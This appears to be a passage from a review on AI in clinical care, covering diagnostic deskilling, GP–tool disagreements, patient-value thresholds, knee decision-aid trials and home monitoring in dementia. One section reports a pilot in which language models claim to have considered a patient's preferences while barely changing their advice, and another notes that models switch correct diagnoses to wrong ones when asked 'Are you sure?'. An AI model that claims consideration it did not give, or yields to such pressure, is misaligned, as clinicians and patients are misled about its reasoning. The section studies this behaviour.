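Loss of skill is the slowest of the effects and the hardest to study. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for it at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

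If the AI caused the fall in adenoma detection, doctors who got used to it missed growths that they would previously have found. But the study compared 1,443 examinations from before and after the AI was introduced, without random assignment, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. Doctors who expect software to point things out may pay less attention when it is off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

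In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 people about software that interprets heart scans. Most of the interviewees were at two English hospitals that had tried the software. Patients worried about over-reliance on AI much more than clinicians or developers did. A few feared that doctors would lose their diagnostic skills, and one asked what would happen in the hospital if the AI crashed.

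Regular work without AI might preserve a doctor's diagnostic skill, but no trial has tested whether it does or how much she would need. If the tool finds melanomas that a GP misses, the patients she sees on days without it get worse care. She could instead practise on old photographs of moles with known biopsy results. Judging twenty a month and then checking the results would also show her which kinds of mole she misjudges.

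A clinician who records her own assessment before opening the AI tool's result practises diagnosis with every patient, and the patient still benefits from the AI. This is probably the strongest argument for that order, even if it never improves the current patient's diagnosis. She gets this practice only if she makes a real effort, and a doctor who knows that an answer is waiting can easily enter a token guess such as "benign?" to unlock the screen.

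### When the GP and the tool disagree

At the hospitals that Baillie and colleagues studied, clinicians considered themselves better than the AI and settled disagreements in favour of their own diagnosis. This keeps the decision with the clinician, but it also means the AI can never correct a clinician's mistake. Always following the AI would discard the clinician's knowledge. A service needs a way to find out whether the clinician or the AI is more likely to be right about a given patient.

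Suppose the GP has written "irregular edge, darker since June, would refer" and then opens the AI's result, which reads "probably benign, no referral needed". She could take five steps.

The clinician rechecks the photograph to make sure that it is sharp, that it shows the right mole and that no hair or shadow covers the mole's edge. If it is poor, she takes another, but she shouldn't keep retaking it until the tool's result and her own judgement match. The practice can set a limit in advance, such as one retake. If either usable photograph gives a suspicious result, she treats the mole as suspicious.

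**Ask whether the man resembles the people on whom the developer tested the tool.** The answer can change the risk a great deal. Before she saw the result, the GP might have put the chance of melanoma at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A negative result changes the odds as follows:

odds after the result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

If the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the odds fall to about 1 to 36, a risk of 2.7%. But perhaps the developer tested it on few people with skin like his, and it finds only 60% of their melanomas. The odds then fall only to 1 to 9, a risk of 10%, so the same result would hardly reassure her.

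The calculation is rough because it treats her suspicion and the tool's result as separate evidence. They are separate where she relies on the change since June or his brother's melanoma, which the photograph doesn't show, but they overlap where she relies on the lesion's edge, which the tool also analyses.

The GP can ask a colleague to look at the mole before hearing the GP's or the AI's opinion, as with a second opinion for a patient who contests a result. If nobody else is in the building, the GP can send a dermatologist a photograph and the history, without either opinion. If she is still worried after checking the photograph, she can refer the patient straight away without anyone's permission.

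**The clinician should tell the patient what is uncertain.** She might say, "The software rates this as harmless. I'm less sure, because the edge is uneven and it has changed. The software doesn't take your brother into account, and I can't tell how well it works on skin like yours. I'd like a specialist to look at it." This tells him why she disagrees with the AI. When patients in the DESIREE groups imagined such a disagreement, they were confused about why it would happen.

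When a clinician overrides the AI, her note should give the software version and her reason, not just "Overrode AI". For example, she could write, "AI result benign, photograph adequate. Referred because of change over three months, irregular edge and brother's melanoma. Patient agrees." This will help if anyone later questions her decision, and it lets the practice learn from its overrides instead of only counting them.

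The same steps apply when the tool flags the mole as suspicious and the GP isn't worried. She may recognise it as a harmless warty growth, common at his age, that the software often mistakes for cancer. But she should be slower to trust her own judgement in this case, because a missed melanoma does much more harm than an unnecessary appointment, and because the Kenyan clinicians often ignored good warnings.

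Referring every patient whom either the GP or the tool suspects of having melanoma would be simpler, but it would add many unnecessary referrals. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 general practice patients, 20 have a melanoma, and the GP and the tool each wrongly suspect 10% of the healthy patients. If their mistakes are unrelated, referring on either suspicion finds between 19 and 20 of the melanomas, compared with 18 for the tool alone, but it sends 186 healthy people to a dermatologist instead of 98. The colleague's opinion is meant to spare some of those 88 extra people a referral.

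Nobody has tested the five steps together. They will slow some decisions, and getting the colleague's opinion takes the longest. A practice could limit the delay by having a one-page summary of the tool's test results ready, since a GP won't have time to search a manual during a ten-minute appointment. The practice should also track what happens to the patients afterwards. If the dermatologist finds that the GP was wrong in nearly all her disagreements with the tool, the GP needs to know, and so does the developer if the GP was usually right.

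## Bringing the patient's values into the decision

Even if the GP and the tool both put the man's risk of melanoma at 7%, she and the man still have to decide whether he should have a biopsy. A doctor would cut out the mole and send it to a laboratory, which would show whether it is cancer. One man would want this done this week, while another who understands the 7% just as well would rather avoid the scar and wait.

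### From a probability to a threshold

If the mole is harmless, a biopsy gives the man a scar and some days of worry for nothing. Call this harm of acting when there is no disease H. If the mole is a melanoma, the biopsy spares him the consequences of missing it. Call this benefit of acting when there is disease B. When the probability of melanoma is p, a biopsy is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

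The decision threshold, p*, is the probability at which the two sides are equal:

p* = H ÷ (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so the man doesn't have to assign a value to a scar by itself. If he thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, H is 1 and B is 19, and his threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. A patient who thinks it is nine times as bad has a threshold of 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The table applies each view to 100 people with a 7% risk.

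| | Missed cancer is 19 times as bad | Missed cancer is 9 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5% | 10% |
| Benefit of biopsy for the 7 with cancer | 7 × 19 = 133 | 7 × 9 = 63 |
| Harm of biopsy for the 93 without | 93 | 93 |
| Choice at a risk of 7% | Biopsy | No biopsy |

The formula can also be used to work out the values a threshold implies. A tool that recommends a biopsy when the risk of cancer is above 5% treats every patient as if they considered a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, even if its developer chose 5% for another reason, such as the number of biopsies a clinic can manage.

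Two people with different values will choose differently only when the risk lies between their thresholds. At 30%, both patients would want the biopsy, and at 1% neither would. A tool that prints only "refer" doesn't show which cases fall in between. In the earlier general practice example, patients with a positive result had an average risk of 16%, but some might have a risk of 7% and others 40%.

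The patient knows how much a scar would bother him, but he can't supply the whole ratio himself, because how much early treatment helps is a medical question. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites an ovarian cancer trial in which starting chemotherapy sooner, because a blood marker had risen, did not help patients live longer. If acting early brings little benefit, B is small and the threshold is high, however much the patient fears cancer.

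B also depends on the alternative to an immediate biopsy. If the man can come back for another photograph in six weeks, waiting is less dangerous than forgetting about the mole. Suppose this halves the harm of not having the biopsy now. For the more cautious patient, B falls from 19 to 9.5 and the threshold rises to about 9.5%, so at 7% he might reasonably wait too.

### Setting the threshold with the patient

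*Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a proposal by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and co-authors from philosophy, radiology and AI. They object to tools that turn a probability into a recommendation at a fixed threshold, often chosen by programmers, without showing the doctor the probability or the threshold. Instead, patients would fill in a short survey before the examination on their attitudes to false alarms, missed disease, overtreatment and quality of life. One suggested question is whether they would rather risk surgical complications for a benign tumour than risk missing a cancerous one.

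The software could use the answers to set a personal threshold by itself, or the doctor could combine the AI's probability with what she knows of the patient's wishes. According to Stanford HAI, patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected arrangements that left the doctor out, and preferred that she set the threshold using their values and the AI's probability. Stanford HAI does not report how many people took part or how strongly they agreed.

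The article's sample thresholds show how easily people can misjudge these numbers. The article suggests 90% or higher for a patient who wants to avoid treatment. By the formula, that patient considers unnecessary treatment at least nine times as bad as leaving the disease untreated. Some people might feel that way about major surgery with little to gain, but hardly anyone would about a mole biopsy. A clinic that offers personal thresholds should therefore convert each one back into a ratio and ask the patient whether it sounds right.

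Researchers have tried to measure such values for decades. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe three common methods:

- **Rating scale:** The patient scores a state of health, for example from 1 to 10.
- **Time trade-off:** The patient decides how many years in good health are worth as much as a longer time in a worse state. If nine healthy years are worth ten years with a disability, the disability gets a value of 0.9.
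- **Standard gamble:** The patient chooses between living with a condition for certain and a gamble that brings either normal health or death. The interviewer changes the odds until the patient has no preference. If that happens at a 5% risk of death, the condition gets a value of 0.95.

Yu and colleagues warn that the answers depend on context and on how the interviewer frames the question. If the man calls a missed cancer 19 times as bad on Monday and 12 times as bad on Friday, his threshold moves from 5% to 7.7%, and software that relied on his answer would reverse its recommendation. Yu and colleagues add that asking each patient takes a long time. Averages from population surveys are quicker to use but may not fit the individual.

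For a single decision, the GP can avoid most of this difficulty because she only needs to know whether his threshold is above or below 7%. She can ask him, "Of 100 people with a mole like yours, about 7 have melanoma and 93 don't. Would you want it removed now, or would you rather come back in six weeks?" Giving both numbers makes the framing more balanced. A survey beforehand could still help him think about the choice, but his answers are an unreliable basis for an automatic setting.

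### The steps of a shared decision

Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, name five things that AI-supported decisions need. The patient should know what the AI contributed, and a clinician should check its output independently. The patient's own stated preferences should shape the plan. Any remaining uncertainty should lead to agreed follow-up, and it should be clear who is responsible for that. For the man with the mole, this could mean the following steps:

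1. **Before the visit,** any message he receives presents the decision as still open, invites questions and tells him when a change in the mole is urgent. He can get the same information on paper or by phone.
2. The GP tells him what the tool did and whether it changed her advice.
3. She checks the result against her own examination and his history.
4. They compare a biopsy now, a referral and another photograph in six weeks. She describes the risks of each over the same period and in the same kind of numbers.
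5. She asks which outcome matters most to him, which burden he would find hardest to accept, and whether anything practical stands in the way, such as a job that he can't do with stitches.
6. They agree on a plan, including who will look at the mole next, when, and what should bring him back sooner.
7. **After the visit,** the GP compares any summary that AI has written with the plan they agreed, and records which of his preferences influenced it.

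Step 4 depends on what the tool's number means. Di Palma and colleagues point out that a score of 0.82 is not necessarily a probability of 82%. The score is a probability only if the developer has defined the outcome, the period and the group of patients, and has shown that the predictions match what happened to those patients. If a tool's "7" is not a probability, the GP can't compare it with anybody's threshold.

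Di Palma and colleagues want software's prediction of a patient's preferences to prompt the GP to ask a question, and never to settle the matter for someone who can speak for himself. They cite a review of 67 studies in which many tools predicted preferences from patients' records, while few helped patients work out their own priorities. Replacing step 5 with a prediction might seem more efficient, but past choices reflect past circumstances. The man may have declined a biopsy three years ago because his brother was still alive and nobody in the family had died of melanoma.

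The framework draws on 21 sources, which one researcher coded alone, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, a similar proposal, lists values such as trust, privacy and safety to help clinicians prepare for patients' questions, and it also leaves testing in practice to future work. Seven steps are also a lot for a ten-minute appointment. If the mole has a 40% risk, the GP can recommend removing it and spend the time on the man's questions. The comparison in steps 4 and 5 matters most when reasonable people would choose differently.

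### When the patient brings an AI answer

The man may have consulted a chatbot before he saw the GP. Suppose he shows her its advice that his mole is very likely melanoma and needs surgery within days. If she dismissed this, she wouldn't learn why he believed it.

Di Palma and colleagues suggest treating the chatbot's answer as part of the patient's history. The GP asks what he typed, whether he uploaded a photograph, what the full answer was, which sources it cited and whether he has already acted on it. Then she asks what he found convincing or worrying. He may reply that the chatbot was the first to take his brother's death seriously, which she needs to know even if the rest of the answer is wrong.

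The clinician then goes through the chatbot's advice with the patient. She can keep what is correct, such as the advice that a doctor should examine a changing mole. She should name the specific mistake, such as treating his family history as proof of cancer or answering without her examination findings, instead of calling chatbots unreliable in general. She explains how the corrected information changes his options, and notes why they accepted, changed or rejected the chatbot's advice.

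Neither patients nor doctors can reliably check an AI's diagnosis by asking it "Are you sure?" Di Palma and colleagues cite an evaluation of ten language models in which this question changed more correct diagnoses to wrong ones than wrong ones to correct ones.

If the man and his GP still disagree, they need to find out what they disagree about. He might accept that the risk is 7% and want the biopsy anyway. In that case, explaining the 7% again won't help, because his threshold for a biopsy is lower than hers.

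Such preparation could improve consultations. Di Palma and colleagues cite Hack and colleagues' hypothesis that well-informed patients will prompt doctors to explain their decisions more fully. But a fluent, false answer could instead start an argument that uses up the appointment, and there is no good evidence yet on which happens more often.

### What the trials of a knee decision aid found

Most publications on AI and shared decision-making don't test anything with patients. The systematic review *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) found 30 conceptual papers, 20 observational studies, mostly of doctors' and patients' attitudes, and only six experiments. (Its abstract gives a total of 66 studies and its results section 78.) The reviewers excluded another 70 studies of AI that predicts risks or outcomes because they mentioned shared decision-making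 without examining it closely enough. The reviewers expect AI to help by clarifying options and matching recommendations to patients' values. The main risks they identify are poor communication, neglect of patients' preferences and tools that developers design without involving users.

Joint Insights, which has been tested in two randomised trials, is a decision aid for people with advanced knee osteoarthritis who are considering a knee replacement. Many of them could reasonably choose either surgery or a combination of exercise, injections and weight loss. The software explains the disease and the treatments, then asks patients how much lasting pain relief they want, whether they are ready to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they accept. An AI model estimates each patient's chances of improvement and complications after surgery. The patient and surgeon both receive a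 report before they talk.

The earlier trial, *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021), tested the full decision aid against its educational part alone in 129 patients at a clinic in Austin, Texas. The follow-up, *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025), repeated the comparison there with 201 patients. The first number in each cell is for the full decision aid and the second is for education alone.

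| Measure | 2021 trial | 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision process, out of 100 | 68.9 and 48.8 | 84.4 and 71.4 |
| Patients who gave the top score for shared decision-making | 88% and 53% | 68% and 59% (difference not significant) |
| Patients who had a knee replacement | 23% and 12% (not significant) | 25% and 15% (not significant) |
| Average consultation, in minutes | 27.1 and 24.9 (not significant) | 24.0 and 22.5 (not significant) |

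The decision process score, which improved in both trials, reflects whether patients felt they had a choice, discussed the advantages and disadvantages, and could state their preferences. The shared decision-making survey measures how much effort staff made to explain the problem and to include what matters to the patient. Its large improvement in 2021 was not clearly repeated in 2025.

In the later trial, patients who had used the full decision aid regretted their decision less after six to nine months, scoring 18.2 on a regret scale compared with 27.2 in the other group. They also received the treatment they had wanted more often, in 91% of cases compared with 76%. Both results are good signs that patients' wishes had more influence.

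The result for knee function is harder to believe. After six to nine months, the average score was 69.5 out of 100 with the full decision aid and 47.0 without, although the groups had hardly differed at three months. The surgery rate was only ten percentage points higher in the group with the full aid. Even if each operation improved the score by 50 points more than other treatment did, the extra operations would explain only about five of the 22 points. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients with the full aid were more engaged and kept to their treatment plans better. Another clinic should repeat the trial before anyone tells patients that a decision aid will improve their knee function.

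The surgeons knew which patients had used the full decision aid and may have talked to them differently. In the 2025 trial, one of the two surgeons had helped develop the aid, and the university has a royalty agreement with the company behind it.

A larger problem in judging what AI adds is that the comparison groups received neither the AI's predictions nor the preference questions. Asking people how much pain relief they want and how much risk they accept requires no AI, and it may have produced much of the benefit. A third group with education and preference questions but no predictions would have shown how much the predictions added.

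The AI also predicted only the results of surgery, because its developers had trained it on data from more than 700,000 people who had a knee replacement. Patients therefore got personal figures for surgery but general information about the other options, whereas Di Palma and colleagues ask for an even comparison. An accurate estimate, such as an 80% chance of improvement after surgery, is less useful to a patient who doesn't know their chance of improving with exercise.

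Results with another personalised tool are mixed. Jayakumar and colleagues describe an online decision aid by Bansback and colleagues that improved decision quality, mainly because patients knew more. A further trial by the same team found no clear advantage in regret, satisfaction or quality of life, possibly because patients and surgeons in the busy clinics may not have had enough time to use the tool.

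### Whether language models adapt their advice

A chatbot's advice depends on how it weighs benefits against harms, even though it applies no visible threshold. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear medical reason for growth hormone. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 to consider his case from the perspective of his doctor, his insurer or his parents. The boy himself might think two extra centimetres worth the effort, while his doctor might weigh a small or non-existent gain against two years of daily injections.

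*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026), a pilot study, tested whether models change their advice when a patient states a preference. It gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 two cases based on notes about patients in Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient had cancer and was on chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model received both cases once without any preference and once with each of 12 statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", and rated how aggressive its own recommendation was from 1 to 5.

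When the case included no patient preference, the average rating ranged from 2.0 for the Claude and Gemini models to 3.5 for GPT-5.2. The rating a patient starts from could therefore depend on which model the clinic had bought. When the case did include a preference, the models always reported noting it, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. The paper gives this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible change, but by its own index the figure is 13% to 27%.

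The advice did not always change in the expected direction either. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu had decided beforehand whether the advice should become more or less aggressive. DeepSeek-R1's advice changed as expected every time, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so in 62.5% of cases. Basu then tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on the heart case only. Requiring it to list the patient's values first did not help. Two other methods, scoring each treatment against those values and disclosing the model's usual leanings, raised the number of expected changes from four to five out of eight, which could easily be chance.

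Two cases are far too few to rank the models or to estimate how they would respond to patients in general. Basu ran each combination only once, and no clinician checked whether a rating of 3 meant more aggressive care than a rating of 2. No one decided how much the advice should have changed, either. A small change can be correct, because a person with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whatever their views on quality of life.

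The pilot gives clinicians good reason not to accept the statement "I have considered your preferences" as evidence that a model took them into account. A GP who uses a chatbot to compare treatments could enter the case twice, with opposite preferences. If she gets the same recommendation both times, either the preference makes no medical difference or the model has failed to take it into account, and she needs to work out which.

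### Inequality and patients who would rather not choose

Personal thresholds could make existing inequalities look like free choices. In their 2025 paper, Jayakumar and colleagues note that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States tend to trust joint replacement less than white patients do and expect less benefit from it. If their survey answers led to a higher threshold because of this distrust, software would recommend surgery to them less often, and their records would show this as their own preference.

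A fixed threshold doesn't prevent this, because a confident patient can talk a GP into an exception that a shy one usually won't ask for. Asking why a patient has a preference would help more. If a patient declines a knee replacement because her sister had a bad experience 20 years ago, the surgeon can tell her what has changed since. If she declines because she would lose her job, she may need a letter to her employer more than a higher threshold. If she just doesn't want the operation, the surgeon should accept that.

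The knee trials suggest that support can reach a varied group of patients. In the 2025 trial, about half the participants were Hispanic or Latino, and just over half had insurance for people on low incomes. The software was available in English and Spanish, and a member of the research team made sure patients had time to read the material. If a clinic buys the software but doesn't pay for such help, the benefit may go mainly to patients who read easily and are used to computers. The clinic could check this by comparing how many patients in each group complete the questions and what treatment they then receive.

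Thresholds also affect other patients. Someone with a threshold of 0.5% would want a biopsy for almost any mole, and his appointment might delay the biopsy of someone with a risk of 30%. A practice could let patients' values decide within a range, say from 3% to 15%. Below the range it would offer another photograph, and above it the GP would clearly recommend a biopsy, which the patient could still refuse. These limits are invented, and a real service would have to justify its own to the public.

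Some patients don't want to weigh up the options themselves. Giorgetti and colleagues cite work on "benevolent coaching", in which patients seek firm but compassionate guidance. A frightened man who has just heard the word "melanoma" may feel abandoned if his GP responds by giving him a questionnaire.

He can share in the decision without doing the arithmetic. The GP can first ask how much he wants to decide himself. If he answers, "What would you do, doctor?", she can apply the practice's usual threshold and give him a recommendation with a reason: "I'd have it removed. The risk is small, but a melanoma is much worse than a scar." She should still ask whether anything would make a biopsy especially hard for him. He might say that only he can lift his disabled wife, and that he couldn't do it with stitches in his shoulder.

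## Using AI in the home

The man with the mole can settle his question in one or two appointments. The 81-year-old woman with heart failure and early dementia lives with an AI tool day and night, including days when she doesn't remember agreeing to it and weekends when few nurses are working. Her home care service has to make most of the important choices before installing any sensors.

### Setting up a monitored home

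The woman, her daughter and the service may each want monitoring for a different reason. Patients in Seoul interviewed by Kim and colleagues cared more about keeping up their daily routines than about long-term goals. One said that thinking about the future made them more anxious, and a care worker described patients who would rather die at home than move to a nursing home. The daughter may mainly want to worry less, while the service may want fewer hospital admissions. All three could probably accept monitoring intended to detect fluid build-up early enough to treat it at home. That purpose rules out tracking when she opens the fridge or who visits her, because nobody needs that information.

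Medda and Gong warn against taking the aim of avoiding hospital admissions too far. Hospital stays can cause delirium and lasting decline in people with dementia, so avoiding them makes sense, but a target for doing so must never delay hospital treatment that someone needs.

Once everyone agrees on the purpose, the rest of the plan can fit on one page. Here is an invented example:

| Question | What the woman, her daughter and the nurse agree |
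|---|---|
| What do the sensors record? | Her weight each morning, her pulse, and how often she gets up at night. There are no cameras or microphones |
| Who sees it? | The nurse sees the readings, and the carer sees what to do. The daughter sees only whether a nurse is dealing with an alert |
| What triggers an alert? | A gain of two kilograms in three days, or three restless nights in a row |
| Who responds, and by when? | The nurse on duty phones within two hours, and the out-of-hours service does so at night and weekends. For severe breathlessness, whoever is there calls an ambulance |
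| How can she pause or correct it? | A button pauses all the sensors until 8 a.m., and she can tell any visitor that a reading is wrong |
| What if something fails? | If no weight arrives by 10 a.m., somebody phones her |
| When do they review the plan? | After two weeks, then every three months and after any hospital stay |

Two kilograms in three days is a common warning sign in heart failure, but the woman's clinician should choose the limit for her.

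People disagree most about cameras. *Investigating an Intelligent System to Monitor & Explain Abnormal Activity Patterns* (Lee, Siewiorek and Bernardino, 2023) reports a focus group with four people who had cared for their parents. One asked the designers to avoid putting cameras everywhere, and the researchers decided to favour other sensors. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) quotes a paid carer who preferred cameras because other sensors would show only that her client was in the room. With a camera, she could leave the room and give the client more independence. Her argument is fair for someone who would otherwise have a carer beside them all day, but scales and a bed sensor are enough for detecting fluid.

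In Medda and Gong's design, each consent covers a particular purpose, recipient and period, so the woman can let the nurse see her weight without showing it to her daughter. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that older people wanted to oversee what a system shares with their health care providers, turn off features such as exercise reminders, and switch off the whole system when they chose. One participant wanted the software to tell others that she was "a happy person".

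A pause button is useful only if the nurse can tell a pause from a fault. The nurse's screen should show "paused by patient until 8 a.m.", because a blank screen could also mean a flat battery. The pause should end automatically in case the patient forgets she pressed the button.

The patient also needs a way to correct the data. If she weighed herself in a winter coat, she or her carer should be able to add a note to that reading. Kim and colleagues suggest that care records show who made each observation and when. Staff would then see the date of an entry such as "resisted medication" and would be less likely to treat the behaviour as a permanent trait.

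Gaps in the data can mislead people. Suppose a patient's electronic pill dispenser has no record of this morning's water tablet. She may have missed it, she may have taken one from an old packet, or the dispenser may have lost its connection. Medda and Gong's design distinguishes a missing record from a missed dose. A carer who confuses the two could give her the tablet twice, so the carer should ask her, check the packets and phone the nurse before giving another.

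Each device can send an hourly signal that it is working, so that if the power or network fails, the missing signal triggers an alert and staff don't assume the patient is well. A battery can cover a short power cut, but a network failure is harder to handle because it may cut off many patients at once. If 80 of a service's 200 patients lose contact and each phone call takes five minutes, one nurse needs almost seven hours to call them all, and some of their phones may not work either. The service should therefore decide in advance which patients to visit first. If the nurse on duty is ill and nobody can cover, the service should tell patients that their readings won't be checked that day, so that they know to phone if they feel unwell.

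### What an alert limit costs

An alert limit affects the team's working day as well as the patient. Suppose a team monitors 200 patients, two of whom are getting worse on an average day. The tool detects 90% of these deteriorations, and each stable patient has a 5% chance of setting off a false alert each day.

- True alerts: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 a day
- False alerts: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 a day
- Total: 11.7 a day, of which roughly one in seven is true
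- Work at 15 minutes per alert: 176 minutes, or nearly three hours a day
- Missed deteriorations: 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a day, or one about every five days

As in general practice, most alerts are false because most patients are stable. Changing the limit to reduce false alerts means missing more deteriorations, and vice versa. The table compares the same limit with a stricter one, which requires a larger change to trigger an alert, and a more sensitive one. The detection rates are invented but plausible for a single tool.

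| | Strict limit | Middle limit | Sensitive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations detected | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Daily chance of a false alert for a stable patient | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Alerts a day | 5.6 | 11.7 | 21.7 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 29% | 15% | 9% |
| Nursing time a day | 1.4 hours | 2.9 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Missed deteriorations | One every 2.5 days | One every 5 days | One every 10 days |
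| False alerts a year for each stable patient | 7 | 18 | 37 |

As the tool becomes more sensitive, each extra deterioration it detects takes more nursing time. Moving from the strict to the middle limit takes about eight hours of nursing per extra deterioration detected, compared with 25 hours when moving from the middle to the sensitive limit.

The sensitive limit looks safest for patients only if the team has time for all the alerts. If the nurse has three hours a day, she can deal with 12 of the roughly 22 alerts it produces. If she can't tell which are urgent, she would find only about one real deterioration a day, compared with 1.6 under the strict limit and nearly 1.8 under the middle one. A service that makes its tool more sensitive without adding staff can therefore miss more sick patients.

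Even at the middle limit, she has no time to spare. If alerts occurred independently, more than 12 would arrive on about four days in ten. Fifteen minutes is also only enough for a phone call and a note, and a home visit takes much longer.

A false alert can interrupt a patient's nap with a phone call or bring a worried daughter to the door. A patient who gets 37 false alerts a year may stop answering the phone or stop wearing the wristband, without which the tool can't detect anything.

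Setting different limits for different patients can help. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients have recently left hospital and account for half of all deteriorations. If the service uses the sensitive limit for them and the strict limit for everyone else, it gets about seven alerts a day, which take 1.8 hours. It misses one deterioration every four days instead of every five. Many services would accept that to free an hour of nursing a day, especially if the nurse spends it visiting people.

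### Asking the patient first

The woman could explain many false alerts herself if someone asked her. Lee and colleagues built a prototype that lets carers ask. Motion sensors record movement around the home, and machine learning identifies activities such as sleeping, eating, using the toilet and leaving the house. Decision trees, which are models whose steps people can follow, then help explain an unusual event by the activity's length, frequency, starting time and place in the order of the day's activities. For example, a carer might read that someone had stayed in bed much longer than usual. The carer can ask for more information, and the older person decides whether to reply and what to share.

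Lee and colleagues had five professional carers and five older people watch and discuss a video demonstration of the system, to get early feedback rather than a full evaluation. Both groups expected faster, more personal help, and they liked that the older person could control what the carer learns. They also questioned how well the system would perform and raised financial and policy obstacles. Nobody used the system in daily life, so the study can't show how many false alerts its dialogue would resolve.

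In the 200-patient example, if patients' replies explain half of the false alerts and the nurse needs two minutes to read each reply, she saves about an hour a day. But if one in ten patients who are getting worse replies "I'm fine" and the nurse believes it, the number of missed deteriorations nearly doubles. This could easily happen. One family carer in the focus group learned only later that their father had fallen and been unable to get up for an hour. A reply should therefore be able to close an alert about a late breakfast, but not one about rapid weight gain.

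*The Feasibility and Integration of a Clinical Decision Support System* (Gayot and Laubarie-Mouret, 2025) describes INTEL@MED-FAISA, a French study of an AI tool for older people. It ran from January to June 2020 in two nursing homes near Limoges, rather than in people's own homes. When a resident fell ill, a nurse went through the tool's questions with them on a tablet. The tool suggested diagnoses and rated the urgency on three levels. A geriatrician elsewhere then did the same from the tool's report, without seeing its conclusions.

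The study covered 18 residents with an average age of almost 89. The tool's urgency rating matched the geriatrician's in 12 of the 18 cases, or 66.7%. Based on the ratings listed for each case, about 46% would have matched by chance alone. For a resident with depression, the two ratings were at opposite ends of the scale. The tool suggested diagnoses in 14 cases, and in 10 of these at least one matched the geriatrician's.

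The study tested whether the arrangement was feasible, not whether residents did better. It found practical problems that would also arise in home care. The tool's list lacked 16 diagnoses that the doctors considered in these older patients. Entering the answers took 15 minutes on average, although one nurse later did it in five to seven. Doctors couldn't tell whether an unticked "fever" box meant the resident had no fever or nobody had checked. Two of the three residents who completed the questionnaire would have preferred a doctor to examine them in person.

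At home, patients may also want to ask software questions, for example when a test result appears online before anyone has explained it. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026) let adults in San Diego discuss their own results with an AI assistant in a test version of their patient portal. One patient asked how worried they should be about polyps in their colon.

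The 131 people who completed the survey gave the assistant an average usability score of 81 out of 100, and 77% were very or extremely likely to use it again. These results are good, but they measure satisfaction, and the study did not test what patients had understood. It also had no comparison group. Apart from some initial checks, the researchers did not record the assistant's answers or review them systematically for errors, so a patient could have rated a wrong explanation highly. More than 80% of the participants had a college degree. Those without one were more eager to use the assistant again, which is a good reason to test it with more of them.

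Wang and colleagues provide the broadest recent review of AI in home care and community nursing. They searched for studies published up to May 2026 and conclude that the 16 they found "do not support broad claims of routine clinical effectiveness". Two of the more encouraging studies concerned follow-up care. Stroke survivors who received AI-supported nursing after leaving hospital became more physically independent and had better results for depression, and a similar approach seemed to improve quality of life for people with diabetic kidney disease. Both programmes combined AI with nursing, so much of the benefit may have come from the nurses. Wang and colleagues also did not formally assess the quality of the studies.

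Some nurses in the reviewed studies feared that relying on AI would weaken the knowledge they gain through touch, smell and conversation. Others found that poorly integrated systems added to their paperwork. Home care nurses were interested in fall detectors and medication support, but this doesn't show that the tools improve care. Better coordination may not keep people out of hospital. Medda and Gong cite a review of reviews that found high-certainty evidence that case management, in which a professional coordinates someone's care, does not reduce hospital admissions.

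### Consent on good days and bad days

A woman diagnosed with early dementia may still be able to decide about the sensors in her home. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, this depends on whether she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice, for this decision and at this time. She may be able to decide about a bed sensor but not about selling her house. Her decision in the morning can still be valid if she forgets the conversation by evening, because under the Act a person who retains the information only for a short time can still have capacity.

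However, the sensors keep recording for months after that conversation. In *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research*, Ko and Cho (2026) bring together 18 earlier reviews, in which human rights and dignity were the most prominent concerns. They point out that declining capacity raises difficult questions about informed consent and whether AI supports or undermines a person's agency. Signing a consent form once can't settle these questions for the whole illness.

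Kim and colleagues asked their patients for consent when they joined the study and again before every observation session. A nurse can't ask before every sensor reading, but she can ask at every visit. She might point to the bed sensor and say, "This shows me if you're up a lot at night. Are you still happy to have it?" If the patient is confused that day, the nurse can ask again on a better day.

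The nurse can also ask the woman, on a good morning, what should happen on a bad evening. She might answer, "If I take the wristband off, leave me alone until breakfast and then ask me." The service should write down her answer in her own words and check from time to time that she still agrees.

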